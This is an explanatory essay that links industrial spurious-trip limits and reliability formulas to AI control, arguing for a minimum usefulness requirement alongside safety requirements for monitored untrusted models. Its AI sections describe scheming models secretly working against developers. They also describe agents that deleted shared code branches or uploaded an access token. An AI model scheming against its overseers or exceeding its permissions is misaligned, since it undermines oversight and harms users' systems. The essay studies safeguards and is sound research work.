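# Setting a minimum usefulness requirement for controlled AI, with spurious-trip limits in industrial safety systems as a guide

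## Safety shutdown systems, spurious trips and AI control

A safety instrumented system (SIS) is a set of sensors, logic and valves or switches, separate from a plant's normal controls, that brings the plant to a safe state when it detects danger. It can fail to act when there is real danger, or it can shut the plant down when nothing is wrong, which engineers call a spurious trip. Process engineers calculate how often to expect each failure and set limits on both. AI developers who put safeguards around a model they do not fully trust face similar failures, because the safeguards can miss harmful actions or block harmless ones.

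The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the two main standards for these systems. IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies it to the process industries, including oil and gas, pharmaceuticals and food. Under IEC 61511, the best protection is a process that is safe by design, and an SIS deals with the risk that remains where such a design is impossible or impractical.

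### One pressure-protection function

*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives the example of fluid flowing from piping that can withstand 139 bar into piping that can withstand only 48 bar. A control valve normally keeps the pressure down on the weaker side. If that valve sticks open, the pressure there rises towards the limit, and something else has to stop it.

Three pressure transmitters measure the pressure independently and send their readings to a logic solver, the part of the system that decides whether to act. When at least two of the three readings reach 48 bar, the logic solver signals two shutdown valves to close. The valves stand one behind the other in the line and are normally open, and closing either one stops the flow. The line then stays shut until someone resets the system. The first edition of IEC 61511, IEC (2003), requires this of every SIS unless its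 specification directs otherwise. Offshore operators use systems of this general kind on pipeline risers, where they act after a primary protection system, as HSE's *Safety instrumented systems for the overpressure protection of pipeline risers* explains.

The whole action, from the measurement to the closed valve, is a safety instrumented function (SIF), and one SIS may carry out several. The rise to 48 bar is a demand, meaning a real dangerous condition that requires the function to act. Demands are often rare. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses the term "low-demand operation" when a function has to act no more than once a year.

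A dangerous failure is one that stops the shutdown function from acting on a demand. For example, two of the transmitters may drift and read low, the logic solver may freeze, or both shutdown valves may seize open. The plant runs as before, so the fault can stay hidden for months. It causes harm only if a demand arrives before someone finds it, but the chance that the system contains such a fault grows with time, as HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* points out. Technicians therefore test these functions at regular intervals.

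Now suppose that the pressure is a normal 40 bar and a part inside one of the shutdown valves fails, which closes the valve and stops the flow. The flow also stops if two transmitters read high at the same time, or if the logic solver sends a false signal. Each of these events is a spurious trip, meaning an activation of the safety function when there is no demand. Spurious trips are always noticed because they stop the plant.

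Spurious trips can happen even when no equipment is broken. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, include false demands among the causes. A fire detector may mistake reflected sunlight for a fire, or it may correctly detect a flame from welding. Some systems are also designed to shut the plant down when their own diagnostics find a dangerous fault, which guarantees an interruption but avoids a possible dangerous failure.

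Either of the two valves can stop the flow, so the function still works if one sticks open, but the plant also stops if one closes by mistake. A third valve in the line would make a failure to stop the flow less likely and a spurious stop more likely. Lundteigen and Rausand conclude that the safer arrangement of this type is also more prone to spurious activation.

With a single transmitter, one false low reading prevents a needed shutdown, and one false high reading trips the plant unnecessarily. With three transmitters and a two-out-of-three vote (2oo3), the system tolerates one false reading in either direction. There is a trade-off between the two failures, but more or better equipment can reduce both at once.

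### Failure on demand and the four safety integrity levels

Engineers express the risk of a dangerous failure as the probability of failure on demand (PFD). Lundteigen and Rausand define it in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* as the average probability that the safety function cannot act if a demand occurs. The average covers the interval between two tests, because the probability is lowest just after a test and rises until the next one.

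A safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four bands of probability of failure on demand (PFD), each a factor of ten wide. IEC (2003) also gives each band as a risk reduction, the reciprocal of the PFD.

| Level | PFD | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

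If a demand comes about once in ten years and the function has a PFD of 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band, the pressure would exceed its limit without protection about once in 2,000 years. SIL 4 functions are rare in process plants, and IEC told designers to avoid them where they reasonably could, because such performance is hard to achieve and maintain over the life of a plant.

These bands cover only dangerous failures. A function that closed its valves by mistake every week could in principle have a PFD in the SIL 3 band, since it might still work on the rare occasions when it was needed. It would stay ready only until the operators became frustrated with the false trips and switched it off.

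### Why a spurious trip counts as a "safe failure"

IEC 61508 unhelpfully classes the faults behind spurious trips as "safe failures". In the definition that Ye quotes, a safe failure results in "the spurious operation of the safety function" to reach or maintain a safe state, or makes such an operation more likely. This wording is from the second edition, published in 2010. A third edition should appear in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

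The classification is reasonable because, if the only hazard considered is high pressure in the weaker piping, the valve should be closed, whatever caused it to close. "Safe" here means that the failure moves the valve toward the state one safety function requires. IADC Lexicon's *Safe Failure* reproduces a note from the technical report ISO/TR 12489 stating that a failure is safe only with regard to a given safety function, and that the concept has no meaning for a part on a warehouse shelf.

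The name "safe failure" is misleading, though, because a plant has more than one hazard. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a valve on the outlet of a production separator, a vessel that splits the flow from a well into oil, gas and water. Closing that valve without reason may itself create a hazardous event. A more familiar example is an airbag that inflates without reason while the car is moving. Even an uneventful trip stresses equipment as the plant stops and starts again, and the restart carries its own risks. Ye adds that people have to investigate each trip and restart the process, with a chance of error every time, and that operators who stop trusting a function after repeated trips may bypass it, which means switching it off and running the plant without its protection.

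Many engineers dislike the term for this reason. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems* says there is nothing safe about a nuisance trip. Not all reliability engineers use the term either. OREDA, a source of reliability data for offshore equipment, classes spurious activations as critical failures because of their effect on production.

The label has also affected design rules. IEC (2003) used a figure called the safe failure fraction, the share of a device's random hardware failures that are either safe or dangerous but detected. A programmable logic solver in a SIL 3 function had to tolerate three dangerous faults if its fraction was below 60%, but only one if it was above 90%. Extra spurious failures would therefore have raised a device's fraction, even if it had as many dangerous failures as before.

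### AI control

AI control refers to safeguards meant to keep an AI system from causing serious harm even if it is misaligned, that is, if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Redwood Research, which introduced the approach, says in *AI Control* that an AI is controlled if it cannot cause damage even when it is egregiously misaligned.

The basic arrangement has two kinds of model. The untrusted model is highly capable but might be misaligned. The trusted model is weaker, and its developers judge it unlikely to cause harm deliberately. The untrusted model does the work because it is better at it, while safeguards, including the trusted model, check what it does. If a piece of work looks suspicious, a trusted model or a person may take it over.

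Developers who take this approach test whether the model could defeat the safeguards if it tried, rather than estimating how likely it is to turn against them. The PFD used in process engineering is also conditional. It is the chance of failure given that a demand comes, so it stays meaningful when nobody knows how often demands will come. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* explains that the organisation's control research has measured safety by the probability of a catastrophe given that the model is scheming, which means that it secretly works against its developers.

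The two failures of an SIS have counterparts in such an arrangement: a missed action, in which a safeguard lets a dangerous action through, and a false block, in which it stops a harmless one. Suppose an AI agent that is freeing up space on a server tries to delete some old log files, and the safeguard stops it because a model might also delete logs to hide something. Like the fire detector in the sun, the safeguard has no fault but has responded to a harmless thing that resembles a dangerous one.

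Each false block delays work, takes a reviewer's time or replaces the untrusted model's work with poorer work from a weaker model. The untrusted model's usefulness under the safeguards is the value that remains after these losses. Usefulness is hard to measure, since a developer could count finished tasks, speed or money and get different answers.

### The safety-usefulness frontier

A graph can show the trade-off, with usefulness on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. Each possible setting of the safeguards is a point. The untrusted model working without any checks is at the bottom right, and the model switched off by the developer is at the top left. The settings in between differ in, for example, how suspicious an action must look before a person reviews it.

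Some of these points are bad choices because another setting improves safety or usefulness without reducing the other. The remaining points form a line that slopes down from the upper left to the lower right. This line is the safety-usefulness frontier. It contains the settings at which neither quantity can rise unless the other falls.

Redwood Research distinguishes two ways a developer can gain safety on this graph. Better techniques push the frontier outwards, so that the same sacrifice of usefulness gives more safety. A larger "safety budget" means that the developer gives up more usefulness, which at the extreme includes not deploying a model at all. In the pressure-protection function, replacing one transmitter with three and a 2oo3 vote pushes the frontier outwards, while adding a shutdown valve moves the design along it, towards fewer dangerous failures and more spurious trips.

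The graph rests on the assumption that developers choose the measures that give the most safety for what must be given up. Redwood Research expects this to hold only some of the time. A company acting under pressure from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff will choose measures that satisfy those people, and these may be far from the frontier. This matters to anyone writing a requirement from outside the company, because the developer will work towards whatever the requirement measures.

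A safety requirement is a horizontal line across the graph, and only the settings above it are acceptable. A switched-off model lies above every such line, just as a plant that never starts up will never burst its piping. We therefore cannot use a safety requirement alone to distinguish a good safeguard from one that blocks everything.

A minimum usefulness requirement adds a vertical line to the graph, so acceptable settings must now be above the horizontal safety line and to the right of the vertical one. If the frontier passes below the corner where the lines cross, no setting meets both requirements, and the developer has to find better safeguards, relax a requirement or do without the model. The graph doesn't show which option is right, but it shows the conflict before deployment, when it is easier to deal with.

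In process plants, IEC 61511 already calls for a maximum spurious trip rate for each safety instrumented function, as well as a safety integrity level (SIL). A controlled AI could likewise be required to meet a minimum usefulness as well as a safety requirement. One worry is that a usefulness minimum could give developers under commercial pressure another reason to loosen their safeguards. In a plant, at least on paper, the spurious-trip limit doesn't permit this, because the function must also meet its SIL. An engineer whose pressure function trips too often can install better transmitters or change the voting logic, so long as the function keeps its SIL, but cannot raise the trip point above the pressure the piping can withstand.

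## Choosing what to count as usefulness

A spurious-trip limit caps the number of trips per year, and anyone with the plant's shutdown log can count them. Usefulness has no such natural unit, so whoever sets a minimum must first decide what to count.

Buck Shlegeris offers several definitions of usefulness in Redwood Research's post on the safety-usefulness trade-off. His argument depends little on which one a reader picks, because he assumes a reasonable developer who would weigh safety against usefulness sensibly under any of them. The choice matters more when setting a requirement, because somebody has to check whether the measured usefulness meets it.

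### Redwood Research's definitions

The broadest definition compares the risk of acting with the risk of not acting. Safety is the probability that the developer's own AI doesn't cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions, and usefulness is the probability that other people don't cause one. Shlegeris first had in mind a developer who has a competitor a year behind and thinks it would be disastrous if that competitor caught up. Anything that slows this developer down increases the danger from the competitor, so it lowers usefulness in this sense.

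Because both quantities are probabilities, the developer can compare them directly. Suppose that a safeguard cuts the chance of a catastrophe caused by the developer's AI from 3% to 1%, but the resulting delay raises the chance of one caused by somebody else from 4% to 5%. The safeguard is worth having, because the total risk falls by about one percentage point. This is the right kind of calculation for deciding whether to deploy a model or how long to hold it back. It would not work as a requirement, because nobody can measure the 4% or the 5%, and a developer who wanted looser safeguards could justify them simply by describing its rivals as more dangerous.

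Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a similar decision in June 2026 when it released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that blocked almost all biology questions, including many harmless ones. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise safeguard would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone. The harm from waiting would have been lost benefit to users rather than a catastrophe, but the company still had to weigh it against the risk of release.

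Another of Shlegeris's definitions is effective serial speed, the developer's rate of progress towards its goals compared with its rate if it ignored action risk completely. For example, a safety measure might have the same effect as slowing all the developer's computing power and labour by 20%, so that an eight-month project would take ten months. This definition suits a developer that uses AI mainly for its own research, because it includes burdens that a count of blocked actions leaves out, such as the hours staff spend on reviews. However, to weigh speed against safety, the developer also needs a model of how its speed affects the risk.

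The baseline is also a problem. A developer rarely runs the same project both with and without precautions, so somebody has to estimate how fast the work would have gone without them. The available comparisons are usually rougher. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which an automated check replaces the user's approval of each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, among business customers who have adopted the mode, its users ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. This figure usefully measures the whole workflow, but the most productive programmers may also be the ones who turn the mode on. The definition also requires a comparison with an agent that has no safeguards, which this figure doesn't provide.

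Redwood Research's control work uses a definition that is easier to test. It defines usefulness as the expected utility of the deployment if the model is not scheming, meaning the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probability. The safety measure mentioned earlier, the probability of a catastrophe, approximates the expected utility if the model is scheming, assuming nothing else such a model does matters much by comparison.

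Usefulness in this sense assumes that the model is not scheming, so a developer can estimate it by giving a well-behaved model ordinary tasks with and without the safeguards and comparing the results.

A model can do damage without scheming. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that deleted branches of a shared code repository after misinterpreting an instruction, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. A safeguard that stops such mistakes raises the expected utility of a model that isn't scheming. In principle, a model could be more useful with safeguards than without them. A count of completed tasks would miss this benefit unless the developer subtracted something for the damage.

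### When the developer and the safety advocate disagree

So far the person who wants safety and the person who runs the AI have had the same aims. Redwood Research also considers a developer who cares much less about the risks than a safety advocate does. Usefulness then means utility as the developer judges it, and safety means utility as the advocate judges it. The two may disagree about how likely misalignment is, or the developer may value commercial gains that the advocate does not. Their aims still overlap, since neither wants an AI to take over.

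This definition suits a negotiation. Employees who can threaten to resign might persuade the developer to accept changes up to some total loss of usefulness, and they would want to choose the changes that add the most safety within that limit. To do so, they need to know how much usefulness the developer thinks it would lose from each change. The definition is a poor basis for a requirement, because the developer knows its own losses best and has a reason to exaggerate them. Shlegeris also doubts that regulators will avoid the disagreement by capping the risk directly.

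Process plants have similar conflicts. *Optimization of Safety Instrumented System Design and Maintenance Frequency* (Redutskiy, 2017) describes oil and gas projects in which governments require a certain safety integrity level (SIL), the operating company wants as little downtime as possible, and the contractors bidding for the work want a cheap design. The paper's model therefore minimises the probability of failure on demand (PFD), downtime and lifetime cost as three separate quantities. The parties can then agree on the number of hours of downtime even if they disagree about how much each hour matters.

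A usefulness requirement needs a quantity like that. For a single AI deployment, the most practical choice is probably the share of ordinary work that still gets done under the safeguards. This share is a proxy for the deployment's expected utility in the case where the model is not scheming. Weighting each task by its value would be better where people can agree on the values.

### Rate, loss per trip and availability

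Process engineers split the cost of spurious trips into a rate and a loss per trip. The spurious trip rate (STR) is the number of trips to expect in a year. For the loss, Torres Echeverria, in a doctoral thesis on the design of safety systems, quotes a simple formula from work on nuclear plants: the time needed to start up again, multiplied by the cost of lost production per hour. Redutskiy adds the cost of repairs and puts the missed demands into the same sum:

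$$C = \mathrm{STR}\,(c_h T + c_r) + c_a\, r\, \mathrm{PFD}$$

Here $C$ is the expected cost per year, $c_h$ the production lost per hour, $T$ the start-up time in hours and $c_r$ the cost of repairs. In the second term, $c_a$ is the cost of an accident and $r$ the number of demands per year. The formula puts both failures in one unit, as the comparison of action risk with inaction risk does, but engineers have failure data and production figures to put into it.

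Availability combines the rate and the loss differently, as the share of time the plant is running. (Engineers also use "availability" for the safety function itself, and the PFD is that function's average unavailability.) The three quantities have fairly close counterparts in a controlled AI.

| Process plant | Controlled AI |
|---|---|
| Spurious trip rate | False blocks per harmless action |
| Loss per trip | What one false block costs, such as a retry, a poorer result or an abandoned job |
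| Availability | Share of the original usefulness that remains |

The measures in the first row have different units. Engineers count trips per year because a plant runs continuously. An AI agent may take a thousand actions one day and none the next, so its false blocks are counted per harmless action. Multiplying that rate by the number of harmless actions in a year gives a figure comparable with an STR.

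Availability also depends on stoppages unrelated to false alarms. Redutskiy modelled an oil storage terminal over a 15-year life. The company's own design had 445 hours of expected downtime, while the nine designs found with the model had between 320 and 369. Those hours include shutdowns for real demands and for repairs of detected dangerous faults, as well as spurious trips.

The difference was much larger for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company suspended the model for all users on June 12, three days after its release, because of new US export controls, and restored it on July 1. The model was unavailable for more than half of its first month for reasons unrelated to false blocks. A requirement based on availability therefore has to specify which stoppages count.

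### Flagged actions, blocked actions and stopped jobs

Even the rate is ambiguous until someone defines what counts as one event. In *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, Lundteigen and Rausand (2008) distinguish three events that engineers often confuse. In a spurious operation, a single element of the safety instrumented system (SIS), such as a sensor or a valve, activates without a demand. In a spurious trip, the whole safety function does. A spurious shutdown is a partial or full stop of the process.

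In the pressure-protection function described earlier, a false high reading from one transmitter is a spurious operation, and the same error in a second transmitter causes a trip. The process then shuts down partly or fully, depending on how much of it needs the flow in that line. A single valve closing when it shouldn't is both a spurious operation and a trip. The process can also shut down without a trip of this function, and Lundteigen and Rausand list human error, failed process equipment and the loss of shared utilities among the other causes.

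Claude Code's auto mode has similar stages. A fast filter screens each action that might do damage and flags the suspicious ones. A slower check examines only the flagged actions and allows or blocks them. When it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and hands over to the user, or the process ends if no user is present.

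When the filter flags a harmless action and the second check allows it, the flag is like the single false transmitter reading, and the only loss is a little time and computing power. A false block is like a spurious trip. The stopped job is like a spurious shutdown, and the user may lose hours of work.

False-alarm rates can differ widely between levels. In Anthropic's tests, the filter flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, but the full system blocked only 0.4%. At that rate, if blocks were independent, a job with 100 harmless actions would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false block, and three in a row would be extremely rare. In practice they are unlikely to be independent, because an agent whose action is blocked will probably try a similar one next.

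A developer could report any of these numbers as "the false-block rate", and a reader who mistook one for another could be wrong by a factor of 20 or more. The share of sessions with a block is even harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, include at least one blocked action, and takes this as evidence that the safeguard is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. The figure alone is not enough to show that legitimate tasks aren't slowed, because it combines correct and false blocks and leaves out what happened after them.

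### How long the plant stays down

Suppose a safety function trips spuriously 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years on average, and each trip stops the plant for 48 hours. The expected loss is 4.8 of the year's 8,760 hours, so availability is about 99.95% if nothing else stops the plant. The same trip rate would give a very different loss if each trip stopped the plant for much more or less time.

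| Downtime per trip | Expected loss per year | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0.8 hours | 99.99% |
| 16 hours | 1.6 hours | 99.98% |
| 48 hours | 4.8 hours | 99.95% |
| 2 weeks | 33.6 hours | 99.62% |

The first two rows use the times that Redutskiy's example implies for repairing a subsystem and for restoring the facility. The loss in the bottom row is 42 times as large as in the top row, although the safety function does not trip falsely any more often.

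Availability can't replace the trip rate, though. A plant that trips once a year for 4.8 hours has the same availability as one that trips once in ten years for 48 hours, but it restarts ten times as often. The loss of trust that Ye warns about also depends on how often operators see a false trip, and probably less on how long each one lasts.

An expected loss of 4.8 hours is also a poor guide to any particular year. Engineers, including Lundteigen and Rausand, often assume that spurious trips follow a Poisson process, meaning that trips occur independently at a constant average rate. At 0.1 trips a year, about 90% of years would have no trip, while a year with one trip would have an availability of about 99.45%. Checking such a low rate would take decades of records from one plant. But a widely used AI agent takes so many actions that its developer can estimate a false-block rate in days,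 provided somebody can tell which blocks were false.

### What happens to a blocked task

Suppose an untrusted model completes 80% of its tasks and a trusted model completes 40%. All the tasks are harmless, but the safeguards divert 5% of them to the trusted model. Out of 1,000 tasks, the untrusted model receives 950 and completes 760, and the trusted model receives 50 and completes 20. Together they complete 780 tasks, compared with the 800 the untrusted model would have completed without safeguards, so 97.5% of the original usefulness remains. If the safeguards blocked the 50 tasks instead of diverting them, only 760 would be completed, and 95% would remain.

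The untrusted model does none of the flagged work in either case, so safety should be about the same. Diverting the tasks therefore moves the safety-usefulness frontier outwards, at the price of running the second model. In general, the share of usefulness that remains is

$$U = 1 - d\,(1 - r)$$

where $d$ is the share of harmless work that the safeguards take away from the untrusted model, and $r$ is the success rate of the fallback divided by that of the untrusted model. Here $r$ is 0.5, and it would be zero if the work simply stopped. Halving $d$ has exactly the same effect as halving $1 - r$, so the fallback matters as much as the rate. If the minimum were 97%, a developer who stopped flagged tasks could afford to lose 3% of harmless tasks to false blocks. One who diverted them to the trusted model could afford 6%, and with a fallback 90% as good as the untrusted model the figure would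 be 30%.

Deployed systems already work like this, although the safeguards on Fable 5 target misuse by people rather than a misaligned model. At launch, requests they flagged were answered by a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and called the fallback "a far better experience than an outright refusal". Two months later, it had changed both terms of the formula for biology requests. A more precise safeguard cut the number of diverted requests by about 85% in the company's tests, and requests that were still diverted went to a stronger fallback, Claude Opus 5. In auto mode, a false block usually leads to a single retry. Anthropic says that if each false block ended the session, even a 0.4% rate would be a serious problem on long tasks.

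Safeguards can divert a much larger share of work to a weaker model than they flag. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5 or Opus 5.5* explains that, after a switch, the conversation stays on the weaker model unless the user changes it back. If the safeguards flag the fifth of 20 requests and the user does nothing, the weaker model handles 16 of them. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and requests that try to extract the model's internal reasoning have no fallback. So the same false-block rate can cause quite different losses for two users with different settings.

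The example also assumes that the flagged tasks are no harder than the rest. If the trusted model could complete only 10% of them, while the untrusted model still completed 80%, the remaining usefulness would fall from 97.5% to about 95.6%, hardly better than stopping the tasks. This could well happen because safeguards tend to flag work where the stronger model's extra ability is most dangerous, which is often also where it is most valuable. After the August update, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. A loss like that could go unnoticed in an average over all users, so usefulness has to be measured separately for each kind of work that matters.

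## Calculating missed trips and spurious trips

The downtime figures in the last section are based on an assumed rate of 0.1 spurious trips a year. Before building a safety function, engineers calculate this rate from the failure rates of its parts. They calculate the probability of failure on demand (PFD) in much the same way. Neither IEC 61508 nor IEC 61511 gives a formula for the spurious trip rate (STR), but Ye derives one from the better-known formulas for the PFD.

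### Two valves, two diagrams

The pressure-protection function has two shutdown valves, one behind the other in the line. Engineers analyse such arrangements with a reliability block diagram. Each block represents a working part, and the function works as long as an unbroken path connects the two ends of the diagram. The diagram shows the logic of the arrangement and may look nothing like the pipework.

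Closing either valve is enough to stop the flow. In the diagram for stopping the flow, where a block means "this valve can close," the two blocks are therefore in parallel, and a path remains if either valve works. The diagram for avoiding a false closure shows the same two valves, but a block now means "this valve does not close without reason." Because neither valve may close by mistake, these blocks are in series, and a single failure breaks the only path.

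The same reasoning applies to M-out-of-N (MooN) voting, in which the function trips when at least M of N channels signal a trip. (A channel is one of several devices doing the same job, such as one of three transmitters.) Because M false signals cause a spurious trip, at least N−M+1 channels must give no false signal to prevent one. An MooN arrangement for stopping the flow is therefore an (N−M+1)ooN arrangement for avoiding spurious trips. In Ye's example, five sensors use 2oo5 voting. Two false readings trip the plant, so at least four of the five sensors must give no false reading to avoid a spurious trip.

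Lundteigen and Rausand express this as the number of faults that each arrangement can tolerate.

| Vote | Dangerous faults tolerated | Spurious faults tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1oo3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2oo3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2oo4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3oo4 | 1 | 2 |

The two numbers in each row are N−M and M−1, so they add up to N−1. A two-channel arrangement can therefore tolerate only one fault, and the engineer has to choose which kind. The smallest arrangement that tolerates one fault of each kind is 2oo3.

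The conversion is easy to forget. According to Ye, a technical report from ISA, a society of instrumentation engineers, gives the wrong spurious-trip formula for 2oo4 because it doesn't treat the arrangement as 3oo4. The oil company Saudi Aramco took its formulas from the same report.

### The formula for missed trips

The main quantity in the PFD formula is the dangerous undetected failure rate, $\lambda_{DU}$, which is how often one channel develops a dangerous fault that its own diagnostics don't find. Such a fault stays hidden until the next test, so the PFD also depends on the test interval $T$.

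For a single channel, the probability of a hidden fault is zero just after a test and rises to about $\lambda_{DU}T$ just before the next one, so the average is about $\lambda_{DU}T/2$. A 1oo2 arrangement fails only if both channels have a hidden fault. The probability of this at time $t$ after a test is about $(\lambda_{DU}t)^2$, which averages to $(\lambda_{DU}T)^2/3$ over the interval.

This last result assumes that the channels fail independently, but often they don't. Torres-Echeverria (2009), in *Modelling and Optimization of Safety Instrumented Systems*, gives the example of two transmitters that depend on one power supply. They might also contain the same faulty component, or a badly trained technician might have installed both. Engineers usually account for this by assuming that a fixed share $\beta$ of each channel's failures, called the common-cause share, affects all the channels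 at once.

Ye's general formula, taken from a reliability textbook, is

$$\mathrm{PFD} = \frac{N!}{(M-1)!\,(N-M+2)!}\,\bigl((1-\beta)\lambda_{DU}T\bigr)^{N-M+1} + \frac{\beta\lambda_{DU}T}{2}$$

The first term is the chance that N−M+1 channels have failed independently, which leaves too few to trigger a trip. The factorials account for the number of ways this can happen and for averaging over the test interval. The second term treats common-cause failures as if they were failures of one extra channel. When M equals N, any single failure defeats the function, so the second term is dropped and $\beta$ is set to zero in the first.

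The formula assumes identical channels and $\lambda_{DU}T$ well below one. It also leaves out dangerous faults that the diagnostics detect, which usually add little because they last only as long as the repair takes.

### The formula for spurious trips

For spurious trips, the relevant rate is $\lambda_S$, the rate at which one channel fails in the direction of a trip. Ye assumes that people notice these faults quickly, so the test interval drops out and the mean repair time $\tau$ takes its place:

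$$\mathrm{STR} = \frac{N!}{(M-1)!\,(N-M)!}\,\bigl((1-\beta)\lambda_S\bigr)^{M}\,\tau^{M-1} + \beta\lambda_S$$

Lundteigen and Rausand derive the same expression step by step. In a 2oo3 arrangement, the first failure among the three channels occurs at a rate of $3\lambda_S$. A trip follows if one of the other two channels also fails before somebody repairs the first, which has a probability of about $2\lambda_S\tau$. Multiplying the two gives a trip rate of about $6\lambda_S^2\tau$, to which common-cause failures must be added. If M is 1, every false call trips the plant, so the rate is $N\lambda_S$.

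The two formulas differ most in the time allowed for a second fault. A hidden dangerous fault can persist for up to a year, while a spurious fault lasts only a day or so. Voting is therefore extremely effective against independent spurious faults, and nearly all remaining spurious trips come from common-cause faults. When M is at least 2, engineers can often shorten the spurious-trip formula to $\beta\lambda_S$.

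### Four designs compared

Suppose, for illustration, that each channel has a dangerous undetected failure rate of 2 per million hours and a spurious failure rate of 5 per million hours. Technicians test the channels once a year (every 8,760 hours), a repair takes 24 hours, and the common-cause share is 5%.

For 2oo3, $\lambda_{DU}T$ is 0.0175. Taking 95% of this and squaring it gives 0.00028 for independent failures, and common-cause failures add 0.00044, so the PFD is about 0.00072. Common-cause failures produce 0.00219 spurious trips a year, and independent failures add about 0.00003.

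| Design | PFD | SIL band | Trips per year | One trip in about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 0.0088 | SIL 2 | 0.044 | 23 years |
| 1oo2 | 0.00053 | SIL 3 | 0.088 | 11 years |
| 2oo2 | 0.0175 | SIL 1 | 0.0022 | 455 years |
| 2oo3 | 0.00072 | SIL 3 | 0.0022 | 451 years |

One design dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Here 2oo3 dominates 1oo1 because it has about a twelfth of the PFD and a twentieth of the spurious trips. It doesn't dominate 1oo2, which has a slightly lower PFD.

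2oo2 has a PFD 24 times that of 2oo3 but trips about 1% less often. That advantage technically keeps it on the frontier, though it's hard to imagine anyone choosing it for this reason.

If the number of devices also counts, each of the four designs has some advantage over each of the others. A single channel is the cheapest. 2oo3 has lower figures for both missed and spurious trips than a single channel, but it needs three channels instead of one.

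Whether the third channel is worth buying depends on the plant. Torres-Echeverria's data for a chemical reactor put the loss at $48,000 in production per trip and $150 million per accident, with a demand about once in 117 years. With those figures, 2oo3 would save about $4,100 a year in lost production compared with 1oo2, but its higher PFD would add about $240 a year in expected accident losses. The most expensive pressure transmitter in the same data costs $4,844, so a third one would pay for itself within two years.

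### How much depends on the common-cause share

With no common-cause failures, the 2oo3 design would trip about once in 32,000 years instead of once in 451. If common-cause failures made up 10% of all failures instead of 5%, its trip rate would double to 0.0044 a year and its PFD would rise to 0.0011, which is outside the band for safety integrity level (SIL) 3. So the engineer's estimate of this percentage can determine which SIL the design meets.

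That estimate often rests on little evidence. *Common cause failures in safety-instrumented systems*, a report on a project to collect failure data from the Norwegian oil and gas industry, notes that few people outside the nuclear industry had systematically studied common cause failures in the field. IEC 61508 offers a checklist for estimating what share of dangerous failures have a common cause, but Lundteigen and Rausand warn that it may not suit spurious failures. For example, a stuck actuator can keep a valve from closing but can't make it close too early.

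The formulas also vary. Lundteigen and Rausand compare three sets, which give similar results for 1oo2 with the rates above, from about 0.085 to 0.090 trips a year. For 2oo3, however, the PDS method, a Norwegian approach to reliability calculations, doubles the common-cause term and so predicts twice as many trips. A calculated STR is therefore accurate enough to distinguish 0.088 from 0.0022 trips a year, but not to choose between designs that differ by a few per cent.

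The same caution applies to any safeguard with several checkers. Claude Code's auto mode has a two-stage check that blocks an action only if both stages flag it, which is in effect a 2oo2 vote. If several AI checkers all missed the same kind of problem, that would be a common-cause failure.

### Spurious trips from healthy equipment and detected faults

Ye's formula covers faults inside the equipment. Lundteigen and Rausand add two more contributions to the STR.

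The first is false demands, such as the sunlight and welding flames described earlier. The rate of spurious trips they cause is the rate of false demands multiplied by $1-\mathrm{PFD}$, because a function that has failed dangerously can't respond to a false demand either. The PFD is normally tiny, so this is practically the rate of false demands. Voting may not help much. If three working flame detectors all detect the same welding flame, a 2oo3 vote trips just as a single detector would.

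The second cause of spurious trips is dangerous faults that the diagnostics detect. Some systems trip when such faults leave too few healthy channels to carry out the safety function, which takes one detected fault in a 2oo2 arrangement and two in a 2oo3 arrangement. The STR formula gives the rate of these trips, with N−M+1 in place of M and the rate of detected dangerous faults in place of $\lambda_S$.

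This can change the ranking. If each channel in the example also has 3 detected dangerous faults per million hours, the 2oo2 design has about 0.053 more trips a year and trips once in 18 years, while 2oo3 has only 0.0013 more and trips once in about 280 years. The 2oo2 design therefore loses the tiny advantage that kept it on the frontier.

Ye handles detected faults more simply, by adding their rate to $\lambda_S$. This is correct if the system counts a faulty channel as a vote to trip. A 2oo2 design would then still need two such votes. An engineer therefore has to know how the logic solver treats a faulty channel before choosing a formula.

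Designers face a similar choice about what a safety system should do when the power fails. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* (2016) explains that most safety systems are designed to shut the process down after a loss of power or certain equipment failures, which can make them prone to spurious activation.

Tests can also cause trips. The formulas above leave this out, so in them testing twice as often lowers the PFD without changing the STR. Torres-Echeverria modelled the testing of a reactor's protection system with and without the chance that a technician trips the plant by mistake. More frequent tests lowered the PFD in both cases, but raised the trip rate only when the model included that chance. In a separate calculation with monthly tests, some arrangements had more trips from testing than from equipment faults.

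### Adding up the whole function

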